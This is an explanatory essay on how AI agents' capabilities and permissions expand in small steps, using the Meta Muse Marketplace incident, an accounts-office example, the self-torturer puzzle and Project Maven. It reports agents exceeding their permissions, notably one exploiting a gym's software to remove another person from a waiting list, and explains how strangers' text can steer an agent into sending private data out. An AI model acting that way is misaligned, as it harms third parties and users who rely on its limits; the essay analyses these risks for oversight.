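# Recognising gradual expansion in what AI systems can do and are allowed to do

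## What expands, and what counts as a step

AI systems gain abilities, and the freedom to use them, mostly in small steps. A company releases a slightly better model, or a user changes a setting to let the software send messages without approval. Gradual expansion is the combined growth from these steps. People can miss it because they tend to compare each step with what they had just before, and do not always add up the total.

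A minor incident from September 2026 contains most of the elements of gradual expansion. Meta had launched Muse, a personal AI agent, earlier that month. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code or sending messages. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says Muse can book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. Matt Robb, a Toronto consumer technology reviewer, let Muse run his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Muse accepted a buyer's offer for a keyboard and gave out Robb's address for the pickup. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 p.m., received an automatic "Yep I'm here!" at 9:27 and left empty-handed at 9:38. Robb heard about the deal late that night. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin,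 2026) takes the timings from a screenshot that Robb posted.

Robb and Meta at first disagreed about whether he had consented to any of this. He went through the records with Meta's team, which settled most of the disagreement. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* recounts that the records showed he had chosen "Allow Always" during set-up, when offered one-time or permanent permission for messages to Marketplace buyers. The messages followed a template that included the pickup address he had typed in himself. He had still expected Muse to check with him before it accepted any particular offer. Mint reported that Meta found no breach of its privacy controls and promised a clearer permission prompt.

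Robb gave a standing permission, which is granted once and stays in force until withdrawn. The alternative is to approve each action separately, and Muse uses both. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), purchases need the user's approval every time, but for other tasks the user can let Muse act without asking and choose how long that lasts. Meta adds that each approval covers only what the user agreed to. That may well have been true of Robb's approval, but it did not help him, because "sending messages to buyers" included more than he had pictured, such as messages that accept an offer or contain an address.

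Muse also made an error with a different item, suggesting to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error. The Indian Express describes a starker example, in which an Australian user's agent, asked to move him up the waiting list for a gym class, exploited flaws in the gym's software and removed another person from the list. Both agents went beyond what they were permitted to do, whereas gradual expansion concerns what people permit, whether or not they notice they are doing so.

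### Agents, tool calls and permission prompts

A chatbot returns text and stops, while an agent runs the same kind of language model in a loop. The model receives a task and a list of tools, which are pieces of software that read a file, search the web or send an email. It then writes a tool call, a short structured request that names one tool and fills in the details, such as the address and text of an email. The model cannot carry out the call itself, so a surrounding program does that and returns the result, and the model then produces another call or a final answer. A single errand may take dozens of calls.

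Every call passes through the surrounding program, so that program can pause and wait for a person. A permission prompt then appears on the user's screen, showing the proposed action and buttons that typically let the user allow it once, allow it always or refuse it. In Muse, a separate component called the Sentinel does the checking, and Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the agent cannot override it. Pressing "always" changes a rule in the checking software but does not change the model.

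### Two quantities that can grow separately

Capability is what an AI system can do when it tries, whether or not anyone allows it. Permission is what the system may do, and has the technical means to do, without asking.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, split the second quantity into affordances, which are what a system has access to, and permissions, which are what it is authorised to do. A system may have access to a social media site, and so be able to read posts, but lack authorisation to publish any, or it may have the authorisation but no access to the site. The distinction is useful to someone designing safeguards, who can remove either one. But an agent acts unasked only where it has both, so one name can cover both when counting steps.

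In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, ExxonMobil, gives each of its AI agents two grades from one to five, one for capability and one for allowed autonomy. They compare this to how an employee who could do a job alone may still need a signature first. One agent finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its capability is level four, meaning it can run an open-ended workflow without anyone supervising its individual actions. The company holds its autonomy at level three, where a person approves consequential actions, because a bad repair can corrupt downstream systems. Another agent answers engineers' questions about oil-field operations. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it give advice.

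ExxonMobil chose those gaps. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can likewise always choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that even a very capable agent has little if it must consult its user before each action. Capability and autonomy can therefore each be high or low, which gives four combinations.

| | Permission stays the same | Permission grows |
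|---|---|---|
| **Capability stays the same** | The same model runs under the same settings. | Robb chooses "Allow Always"; the model is the one he had a minute earlier. |
| **Capability grows** | A firm swaps in a better model and leaves every setting alone. | A vendor releases a better model and, in the same update, makes fewer prompts the default. |

The case at the bottom left is easy to underrate because the wording of a standing permission stays the same when a better model arrives, even though the permission now covers more. Permission to message buyers covers stilted replies from a weak model and skilled bargaining from a strong one. Muse can also set up its own connections to outside services that have a public API, so its ability to write code widens what a user's general grant of access covers. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president for AI products, told Engadget, in *Meta reveals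 its AI agent*, that users "just have to get more and more comfortable with giving it access to more". By his account, users are meant to give the product more permission over time. The drawback, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) states, is that higher autonomy comes only with less frequent or weaker outside direction.

Most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). These benchmarks measure what a model can do in a test, but not what people have allowed it to do in actual use.

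### Steps, trajectories and baselines

A step is a single change in capability or permission that someone decides on or releases at one time. Robb took a step by pressing a button, but the person affected isn't always the one who decides, since a software company can take a step for millions of customers by shipping an update. Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at Wharton, expects much adoption of agents to happen this way. He told The Indian Express that people may learn to delegate more and more as automation features appear in products they already use.

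A trajectory is the direction and total size of a series of steps, measured from a stated starting point. There are two common ways to choose that point. A fixed baseline is a starting state that is recorded and compared with every later state. A rolling baseline moves with time and might be last month's state or the previous model. Let *P*₀ be the set of things an agent may do without asking on the first day and *P*ₙ the set after *n* steps. A rolling comparison gives the difference between *P*ₙ and *P*ₙ₋₁, and a fixed comparison gives the difference between *P*ₙ and *P*₀.

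Suppose the accounts office of a small firm installs an agent. On the first day, it needs a person's approval for every action. The office manager finds the prompts tiresome, and at the end of each week chooses "always allow" for one more kind of action. The model stays the same, and only the agent's permissions expand.

| Week | New standing permission | Compared with the previous week | Compared with the first day |
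|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read files in the shared folder | No more prompts for opening documents | Reads the office's files unasked |
| 2 | Read the office mailbox | Reads mail as well as files | Reads the office's files and correspondence |
| 3 | Edit and save files | Corrects spreadsheets it could already read | Also alters the office's records |
| 4 | Send messages to colleagues | Reports its own corrections | Also writes to staff |
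| 5 | Send emails to suppliers | Writes to suppliers as it already did to colleagues | Also speaks for the firm to outsiders |
| 6 | Pay supplier invoices of up to $500 | Pays small bills it was already checking | Reads mail, alters records, writes to outsiders and spends money, with nobody approving any of it |

Both descriptions are accurate, but they have different uses. If a supplier receives a strange email in week five, the manager wants the rolling comparison, because the latest change is the most likely cause. The fixed comparison shows how much the office has handed over. Each comparison also involves a different decision for the manager. In week six, the manager decides whether the agent may pay small bills. If someone had proposed everything in the last row on the first day, the manager would have had to decide whether software should read the firm's mail and spend its money unsupervised.

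The number of steps does not measure how far an agent's permissions have expanded. The manager could have made all six grants at once with the same result, and permission to pay money matters more than permission to open a folder. A coarse scale does little better, because it would record the six grants as a single change. On ExxonMobil's scale of allowed autonomy, the office agent starts at about level three, where people either approve actions or can reverse them. The early grants leave it there, since the office can restore an edited file. An email to a supplier or a payment is harder to take back, so the agent reaches level four around the fifth or sixth grant.

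Steps can also go backwards. Zheng and colleagues' scheme lets the company lower an agent's autonomy as well as raise it, and Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps. But withdrawing a permission does not always restore the starting state. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto said in the Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen. If the accounts office cancelled its second grant in week seven, the agent would lose access to new mail, but copies or summaries of the old mail might remain in its memory.

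### Changes that resemble gradual expansion

A sudden jump in ability is a single step large enough to stand out, such as a new model that completes work its predecessor could not do at all. A rolling baseline, such as a comparison with last month, is enough to catch it. Gradual expansion may reach the same total without a large change in any one month. Whether a change looks sudden also depends on how often people check. An auditor who visits the accounts office twice a year would see six weekly grants of permission as a jump.

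A planned staged rollout can consist of exactly the same steps as gradual expansion, but someone states its end point before the first step, usually with conditions for moving on. If the office manager had written down all six grants at the start, with $500 payments as the last stage and a check before each one, somebody would have had to judge the total at the outset. ExxonMobil's data agent comes close to this. The company could start the agent on advice alone and move it to supervised action as the means of undoing mistakes improve, but has declined to let it run unsupervised on a platform its production work depends on. A plan to "expand as confidence grows" has stages but no end point, so it doesn't ensure that anyone judges the total before the first step.

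Function creep is the use of a system for purposes other than its original one. The United States introduced the Social Security number in 1936 to record workers' earnings, and tax officials, the armed forces and banks later adopted it as a general identifier. Function creep can happen without any new capability or permission, as it would if the office manager began using the agent's existing access to the mailbox to find out which employees answer slowly. The six grants in the table, by contrast, all serve the original purpose of handling the accounts, so a review that checks only for changes of purpose would miss them. Function creep and new permissions often occur together, because a new use is a common reason to ask for a new permission.

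### Loss of control

Gradual expansion matters to the study of catastrophic risk because, if companies and governments take many such steps with far more capable systems, people might become unable to control those systems, even though no single decision looked dangerous. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, think that loss of control would most likely emerge gradually, and Stix and colleagues warn that it may be hard to say when control was lost.

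Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. Definitions differ on how final that state must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control where regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that writers on the subject seldom define control. It ties control to setting and achieving goals, and allows that people can lose it by degrees to quite ordinary systems. In the Muse case, Robb could give Muse new instructions and disconnect it, so he never came near to losing control under the stricter definition, though under the looser one he arguably lost a little control over the sale of a keyboard for an evening.

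## How acceptable steps add up to an unacceptable total

The office manager in the accounts example could have defended each of the six weekly grants and still have refused all six if they had been requested together on the first day. Some of the reasons are purely arithmetical.

### Compounding change and accumulating risk

Suppose a company reviews a new version of its agent only when the number of actions the agent takes each day without approval has changed by at least 15% since the previous version. Each new version raises the number by 10%, so none triggers a review. After twenty new versions, the number is about 6.7 times its original value (1.1²⁰). The company's rule uses a rolling baseline. If it used the original version as a fixed baseline, the second new version would show a 21% rise and trigger a review.

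This calculation assumes that each 10% increase applies to the previous version's value. If every version instead added a tenth of the original amount, twenty versions would only triple it. They would still pass unreviewed, because the increase over the previous version would start at 10% and fall to about 3%. The calculation also assumes that one number captures what the company cares about. A large total is not bad in itself, since an office might welcome an agent that correctly files 6.7 times as many invoices.

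Risks accumulate differently. If each of fifty steps adds an independent 1% chance of serious harm, the chance that all fifty turn out harmless is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the chance that at least one causes serious harm is about 39%. Adding the fifty risks together would give 50%, which is too high because it counts the same outcome twice whenever two steps go wrong.

The total depends on whether the risks are independent. It could be as low as 1% if all fifty risks came from one shared flaw, which the system either has or lacks, and it would be 50% if no two of the harms could occur together. A company that has estimated each step at 1% but doesn't know how the risks are related knows only that its total lies between those figures. The calculation also counts each step's risk only once, but a standing permission remains in force. If each of the fifty permissions carries an independent 1%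 risk per year from the start, the chance of harm is 39% after one year and 63% after two.

Whether 39% is too much depends on what the steps bring in return. Suppose a harm would cost a firm $1 million and could happen only once. A 1% chance of it costs $10,000 on average. If each step saves the firm $12,000, each is worth taking, and so are all fifty together, since they save $600,000 against an average loss of about $395,000. If each step saves only $4,000, the fifty together are not worth taking, but neither was any single step, and someone approved it because 1% seemed negligible. So when benefits add up and losses can be measured in money, a bad total means that somebody misjudged the steps. Averages are a poorer guide to harms that no saving could make up for. A person might accept a 1% chance of such a harm for a good enough reason but refuse a 39% chance whatever the benefit.

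### Permissions in combination

Both calculations treat steps as separate amounts, but permissions interact. Ten permissions form 45 pairs. An eleventh raises the number to 55, so the person who grants it accepts ten new pairs, although the request shows only one item. The number of groups of three rises from 120 to 165. Most of these combinations are harmless, such as reading a calendar and changing screen brightness. The counts measure how many combinations a thorough reviewer would have to consider, not how dangerous they are.

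In June 2025, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, described a "lethal trifecta" of permissions for an AI agent: access to private data, exposure to content that strangers can write, and a way to send information out. The combination is dangerous because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish its user's requests from those a stranger has put in an email or a web page. An agent with all three permissions might follow the stranger's request and send the private data away.

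This kind of theft requires all three. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without strangers' text no outsider can steer the agent, and without a way to send data out it stays where it is. Each pair is therefore acceptable by this test, so a reviewer who checked all 45 pairs could miss the problem. The accounts office shows how the problem can build up, assuming that staff wrote everything in the shared folder.

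| Week | New standing permission | Private data | Strangers' content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read files in the shared folder | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Read the office mailbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Edit and save files | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Send messages to colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Send emails to suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The manager completes the set in week five by answering a prompt that mentions only suppliers, but permission to email suppliers is not especially risky. If the manager had allowed outgoing email first and connected the mailbox last, connecting the mailbox would have completed the set. The risk a permission adds depends on which others are already in force, so nobody can estimate it from the request alone. This is also a reason to distrust the 39% figure, because separate estimates for fifty steps leave out any harm that needs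 two or three of them at once.

### The self-torturer

A series of steps can also end badly even when the steps do not interact and the person taking them knows everything about them. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who agrees to wear a portable medical device that passes an electric current through his body. The puzzle has five premises.

1. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and starts at 0.
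2. Each week the man may leave the dial alone or advance it by one setting. He may never turn it back.
3. He receives $10,000 for each advance.
4. He cannot feel any difference between one setting and the next.
5. He can feel the difference between settings that are far apart, and at 1,000 the pain is so bad that he would gladly give up his whole fortune, $10 million by then, to return to 0.

At the start of every week, Quinn allows the self-torturer a period of free experiment, in which he can try any setting before the dial goes back to where it was. He can find out in the first week what 1,000 feels like, so his problem isn't ignorance. The pain at 1,000 doesn't have to be extreme at any given moment for the outcome to be bad, because, as White (2015) points out in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, he will feel it for the rest of his life.

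The third and fourth premises imply that he prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000. The fifth implies that he prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences run in a circle. Standard rational choice theory forbids this because it requires preferences to be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Yet each of his preferences looks sensible. If he moves up one setting every week, he reaches 1,000 in a little over nineteen years.

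It is fairly obvious that he should advance for a while, collect a good deal of money and stop before the pain gets bad, but it is harder to explain why. White distinguishes two questions that an explanation must answer. The first is what mistake he makes if he goes all the way to 1,000, given that every advance made sense. The second is what could justify stopping at, say, 300, when 301 feels the same and pays $10,000 more.

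### Plans, projects and categories

Quinn's own answer is resoluteness. The man should choose a reasonable stopping point at the outset and keep to it. He will be tempted to go on when he gets there, but he foresaw that temptation when he made the plan, so it gives him no new reason to change his mind. A staged rollout whose end point is fixed in advance has the same structure.

Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, ask what is wrong with a woman who plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26. She has more money, her pain is tolerable and she likes 26 better, so it seems harsh to call her irrational. White raises the more damaging case of a man who never makes a plan and drifts to 1,000. He has broken no resolution, but he has certainly gone wrong, and White would judge him against the plan that it would have been reasonable to adopt. By that standard,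 an office manager who never wrote down an end point can still be criticised if the agent ends up with permissions that no sensible plan would have included.

Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that no single advance has to be a mistake. They compare the man's situation to writing a book, which has no exact conditions for success. No particular minute of typing is necessary, and the writer could always read one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon and still finish. But a writer who reads one more article every time will never finish. The failure lies in the whole pattern of activity, and nobody can name the minute when it happened. Living relatively free of pain is the same kind of project. To succeed, the self-torturer must stop somewhere tolerable, and he is permitted to turn down $10,000 at some point to do so, but there is no exact point at which he must stop.

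They also insist that a choice in a series differs from the same choice made once. Their example is Barry, who has chronic back pain. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will worsen the pain imperceptibly. Many injections would leave him in agony, but he trusts the researchers to give only one, so he should surely take the money. A self-torturer with the same pain and the same offer may refuse, because he knows that more offers are coming. An account of the puzzle based only on the current offer cannot explain this difference.

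In *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* (2015), Chrisoula Andreou argues that the usual description of the puzzle is misleading. On that description, a series of rational choices leads the man to a result that serves his preferences worse than his starting point did. But because his preferences run in a circle, he would prefer another setting wherever he stopped. At 300 he would rather be at 301, and at 1,000 he would rather be at 0. The existence of a preferable setting therefore can't be what distinguishes 1,000 from the others. Andreou points out that people also sort options into categories such as good, poor and terrible. Setting 1,000 is terrible, while 300 may not be. A rational person avoids ending up in a needlessly low category, even if that means settling for something slightly less attractive than the next option.

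Of these answers, Andreou's is perhaps the easiest to apply to permissions. Every week, the office manager has asked whether one more grant would make the agent more useful, and the answer has always been yes. The manager could instead ask whether the agent's current permissions, taken together, are acceptable for an accounts office. This requires no advance plan, but the manager must be able to say where "acceptable" ends.

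### The sorites paradox and similar options

Drawing that line runs into the sorites paradox. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. If that is always true, a single grain left after removing all the others is still a heap. The same reasoning implies that an agent that nobody supervises is still a supervised agent, because no single extra permission seems to make the difference. Almost nobody accepts the conclusion, though philosophers disagree about which part of the argument to reject. People still draw lines without settling that question, such as a voting age of 18, even though the line could have been slightly higher or lower.

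Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, find the same argument inside Quinn's fourth premise. If setting 0 causes no discomfort, and every setting feels the same as the one before, then setting 1,000 causes no discomfort either, which contradicts the fifth premise. So at least one advance along the dial must change how the wearer feels, even if the wearer's senses are crude. They give the example of a meter that displays only whole kilovolts. If someone raises the voltage in tiny steps, one step will change the reading from 0 to 1.

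The wearer, whom they call Alice, could discover the differences by returning to the same settings many times and recording how each felt. She might find that she reported no discomfort 82% of the time at setting 10 and 81% at setting 11, a difference that a single comparison would miss. Raffman's earlier suggestion, which Andreou draws on, helps to explain why. Two patches of colour can seem to belong to different categories when a person judges each alone, but to the same category when the person sees them as a pair. In the same way, a reviewer who always compares two consecutive versions side by side might honestly report no important difference at every release.

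Correcting the fourth premise does not dispose of the puzzle, because someone can grant that each advance may hurt very slightly and still say that $10,000 is worth it. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that Alice is then using a shortcut, which the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein found in experiments. People who compare options on two scales often ignore a scale on which the options are nearly alike and decide by the other one. Consider three job applicants:

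| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but treats a difference of one point as no difference. The employer prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, because of their experience. But Z is two points more intelligent than X, which is enough to count, so the employer prefers Z to X. The preferences are circular because the employer twice treated a real difference as none, as Alice does a thousand times with pain.

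Voorhoeve and Binmore admit that the shortcut saves effort and usually does no harm. When it fails, they suggest judging every setting against setting 0 instead of against its neighbour. Alice might decide that setting 11, with its $110,000 and occasional slight discomfort, is worth as much to her as a gift of $60,000 with the device switched off. She might also be willing to pay $50,000 to avoid setting 749, despite the $7.49 million that comes with it. Each setting then has one value on a single scale, so her preferences cannot run in a circle. This method applies a fixed baseline to a decision. They note that settings close to 0 still resemble it, so the small pains there may again escape attention, and they recommend judging those settings from a distant one. The accounts office has the same difficulty in its first week, when the fixed and rolling comparisons are identical. A manager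 who wants an early warning would have to imagine a much more permissive arrangement and ask how far the first grant goes towards it.

Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that settling on a value for each setting does not help with every version of the problem. Their example is smoking. If smoke damages the lungs gradually, a smoker can look for the point at which the growing harm outweighs the pleasure of another cigarette. But if each cigarette carries a small, independent chance of causing a cancerous mutation, every cigarette involves the same trade-off. Standard theory then seems to leave only two rational policies, never smoking and always smoking. Yet someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits to avoid too great a risk is surely reasonable.

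The fifty steps, each with a 1% risk, have this second form. The standard verdict is defensible when the harm has a price, as the example of the firm with the $12,000 savings showed. It is much less convincing when people have a limit on the total risk they will run. The thirtieth step is no different in itself from the third, so the only reason to refuse it is that twenty-nine others came before it.

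### How well the puzzle fits AI

Unlike the self-torturer, who may never turn the dial back, users and companies can often reverse a step by cancelling a permission or going back to an older model. For many everyday uses of agents, this removes the most frightening part of the puzzle, since someone who goes too far can retreat and lose little. It also makes the combination problem easier to fix, because withdrawing any one part of Willison's trifecta is enough. Other steps are permanent. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot retrieve the copies. Some steps are reversible in principle but hard to undo, such as handing over work that the office's staff then forget how to do.

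People can also measure the differences between AI systems, by counting permissions or running tests, but measurement alone doesn't solve the puzzle about imperceptible changes. The self-torturer can read the number on his dial every week, and he still needs a way to get from that number to a decision. Measurement helps him only when he uses it as Alice does, to find out how much worse he feels and what that is worth to him. A firm that knows its agent has 40 standing permissions is in much the same position until it decides what those permissions put at risk.

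Before he decides, the self-torturer can try the last setting and have the dial put back. People making decisions about AI can do this only on a small scale. A company can give an agent wide permissions in an isolated copy of its systems and see what it does, but nobody can try out a world where most firms and governments rely on such agents for a week and then decide whether to begin. The puzzle also assumes that the last setting is unbearable. People disagree about whether a given series of steps in AI would end so badly, and the puzzle doesn't help settle that.

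### Many people, many small decisions

In Quinn's puzzle, one man makes all thousand choices. With AI, a software company ships an update, a manager approves a permission and a colleague connects a mailbox, and perhaps none of them knows what the others have done. A model from economics fits this better. In a 1966 article, the Cornell economist Alfred Kahn described "the tyranny of small decisions", and his main example was the passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York.

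The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only reliable way to reach the town in all seasons and weather. When conditions were good, people travelled by car, bus or plane. The railway could not earn enough from the remaining journeys, and it closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of its passengers. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts the case with passages from Kahn's article. Each traveller chose how to make one trip and could reasonably assume that it would not decide whether the line survived. The railway, however, decided whether to keep the service by adding up those trips. Nobody asked the travellers whether they wanted a town without trains. Kahn wrote that a hundred consumers might each choose an option but not have voted for the combined result. He blamed "the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

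Kahn proposed a test of whether the closure was a mistake. Each resident would estimate how much they would have pledged each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If the pledges exceeded what people had spent on fares, the market had failed to reflect something they valued. Kahn believed the pledges would have been higher, but he based this on his own answer to the question. The railway may have been right to close the line, and regret over the outcome does not prove that the small decisions behind it were wrong.

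Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied the idea to ecology, using examples that included the Florida Everglades and the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts. Almost half of those marshes disappeared between 1950 and 1970. No one planned the loss, which happened as owners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts, one decision at a time. Odum thought the public might well have chosen to protect the marshes if asked.

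Agents could follow the same course as the trains. A hundred offices might each choose a product with few permission prompts over a more cautious one, assuming the cautious one will stay on the market for work that needs it. The vendor, seeing only the sales, would then drop the cautious product, and the offices' combined choices would have removed an option that each of them wanted to keep.

Dividing the decisions among several people also weakens the answers to Quinn's puzzle. Resoluteness helps little when no one person can make the plan and keep to it. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a closer variant, the amnesiac self-torturer. At each setting he has forgotten the earlier ones, believes that an accidental injury causes his pain and has no reason to expect another offer. He advances every time and ends in misery, though he has done nothing irrational given what he knew. Approvers who each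 see only one request are in his position, and urging them to be more careful with that request will not help much.

Knowing about the other requests can make a difference. Barry should take the $100,000 for his single injection, but Tenenbaum and Raffman add that he may refuse the same injection if he knows that researchers all around his university are running similar experiments. In the accounts office, whoever receives the prompt about emailing suppliers would need to know that a colleague connected the mailbox three weeks earlier.

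## When one step makes the next more likely

In the accounts office, connecting the mailbox in week two may have made the week-five permission more likely. Once the agent could read suppliers' emails, it could also draft replies, and a manager who had to copy out and send each one by hand had a new reason to grant the later permission. If so, the six permissions already granted raise the chance of a seventh. But perhaps the office was short of staff all along, and the manager would have granted each permission regardless of the earlier ones. The record of grants would look the same, but the series might stop as soon as the office hired someone.

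### The slippery-slope argument

A slippery-slope argument opposes a proposed step, A, because it may lead to a feared later step, B. The argument has four premises.

1. A is acceptable, or nearly so, when judged alone.
2. B is unacceptable.
3. Taking A would make B materially more likely.
4. The added risk of B outweighs the benefit of A.

The conclusion is that people should refuse A. Most disputes are about the third premise, which compares two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance of B if people take A, and *q* the chance of B if they refuse it. If B would do harm *H* and A would bring benefit *V*, refusing A makes sense when (*p* − *q*) × *H* is greater than *V*.

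Suppose A brings 10 units of benefit, B would do 100 units of harm, and B follows A 30% of the time. If B would have happened 25% of the time without A, then A adds only 5 units of expected harm and is worth taking. If B would have happened only 5% of the time without A, then A adds 25 units and is not worth taking. An observer who saw only cases where people took A could not tell these situations apart. So a list of steps, each larger than the last, does not by itself show that any of them caused the next.

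The argument is a fallacy when someone predicts B but gives no reason to think that *p* is higher than *q*. Such arguments are common enough that the legal scholar Frederick Schauer said in 1985 that it is possible for "the cognoscenti to sneer" at all slippery slope arguments (quoted in *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope*). In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh agrees that a bare warning is too abstract to persuade anyone. He thinks it becomes a fair prediction once it describes a specific way A would lead other people to choose B, because listeners can then judge how likely that is.

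Volokh disputes the common reply that people who can draw a line between A and B now will be able to stop later, because different people may be deciding by then. Someone who supports A and opposes B has to ask where others will draw the line, and a logical distinction won't help if most voters don't care about it. He concedes that slippery slopes would be rare if everyone were well informed and held firm views, because moderates could join one side to pass A and the other to block B. A can also make B less likely, for instance by satisfying a public that would otherwise demand something stronger.

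### Five mechanisms

The clearest mechanism Volokh describes is cost. He imagines a proposal to put police cameras on street lamps. Of the voters, 20% want no cameras, and another 20% want them only if the police soon erase the recordings and don't use face recognition. The other 60% want permanent archives and face recognition, but would accept the limited scheme. Of the 80% who want cameras in some form, three in ten still vote against buying them because of the expense.

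| Proposal | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full surveillance, at the outset | 42% (seven-tenths of 60%) | Fails |
| Limited cameras, at the outset | 56% (seven-tenths of 80%) | Passes |
| Full surveillance, once the cameras are paid for | 60% | Passes |

Voters who want only limited cameras can help bring about a broader surveillance scheme they oppose, even if nobody changes their mind about surveillance, because their votes pay for equipment the broader scheme can use. In the same way, a retailer might spend $200,000 connecting an agent to its order records so that the agent can answer customers' questions. Refunds alone would never have justified that expense, but once the connection is in place, letting the agent issue them takes an afternoon's work. By then the retailer has also found and fixed many of the early mistakes, which lowers the cost further.

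Some people also like a halfway position least. An employee might prefer handling refunds personally to using an agent, but prefer an agent that works alone to one that stops for approval forty times a day. Volokh calls these multi-peaked preferences. Someone who holds them will oppose introducing the agent but, once it is in use, support removing the approvals.

A first step can also change attitudes. People often treat the existence of a rule as evidence that it is sound, and Volokh thinks this is frequently reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote may infer from the ban on it that it is dangerous, since lawmakers presumably consulted experts. He expects the effect to be strongest on complicated subjects where few people hold firm views. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system write to patients as long as a doctor signs every letter. Other hospitals may take this as a sign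 that the practice is safe, and over time people may remember the precedent as "AI may write to patients" and forget the signature. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* gives another reason to watch the wording. Steps in law and policy usually need a justification, and a broad one given for the first step can also be used for the next.

The evidence from the first step may also mislead. If complaints fall after the hospital introduces its AI letters, managers may credit the letters when a new telephone line was responsible.

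Third, one step can make the next more likely by shifting political power. Volokh supposes that half of a population owns guns, and that 80% of owners oppose a handgun ban while 75% of non-owners support one, so the ban has 47.5% support. If a law requiring costly training classes gradually reduces owners to 40% of the population, support rises to 53%, although opinion within each group is unchanged. With AI, the shift could favor expansion. A state that lets AI systems give basic legal advice creates a new group of companies, employees and satisfied customers who have a stake in letting those systems do more, such as file court papers, and who can lobby for it.

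Momentum depends on how powerful a group appears to be. Legislators rarely know how much a vote will hurt them politically, so they take a group's recent victory as a sign of its power. If AI companies defeat a bill requiring human approval of automated benefit decisions in one state, legislators elsewhere may conclude that a similar bill is not worth the fight, even if the first bill failed for local reasons and the companies have no more money or supporters than before.

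Finally, a change can pass because it is too small to be worth opposing. Voters and legislators have limited time, reporters would rather cover a new policy than another extension of an old one, and people who object to every minor proposal risk looking like extremists. A notice that an AI assistant can now open one more application is easy to let through. Unlike a change in attitudes, this mechanism doesn't require anyone to start to favor the later steps.

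A slippery slope can have many possible mechanisms and still be unlikely. Volokh describes six ways in which gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two of them fairly plausible, both of which work by making confiscation cheaper or legally easier. He admits that the mechanisms are hard to test, and hopes that others will study cases where a slippery slope seemed likely but did not happen.

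### Military use of AI since 2017

The military use of AI is one such history. Most of the steps have dates, and the people who took them gave reasons. Several steps concern a supplier's usage policy, the contract terms on what a customer may do with a system. These terms give the customer permissions, but they also set the outer limit on what the system may be told to do.

On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary, set up a small team to bring machine learning into military intelligence. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017) that the department had to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Drones were collecting more video than analysts could watch, and the team's modest first task was to help sort it with software. Breaking Defense (2017) said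 this was "not SkyNet", the fictional AI that starts a nuclear war. The department said the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects, chosen especially for the fight against Islamic State. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the team began with six members, and its software was soon in use against Islamic State and popular with the intelligence staff who used it.

Since 2017, Maven has grown from software for sorting video into part of how the military chooses what to strike. The Pentagon credits it with targeting support for American air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, and by 2026 an estimated 80,000 US personnel used the system.

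There is a fairly good case that Maven's earlier uses made later ones more likely. Rivalry with other powers was the stated reason from the beginning, and it might well have produced a large military AI program without Maven, but it does not explain why the expansion happened through this particular system. Lower costs explain that, because a new use could draw on software, data connections and trained staff already paid for. Early praise from users probably helped as well.

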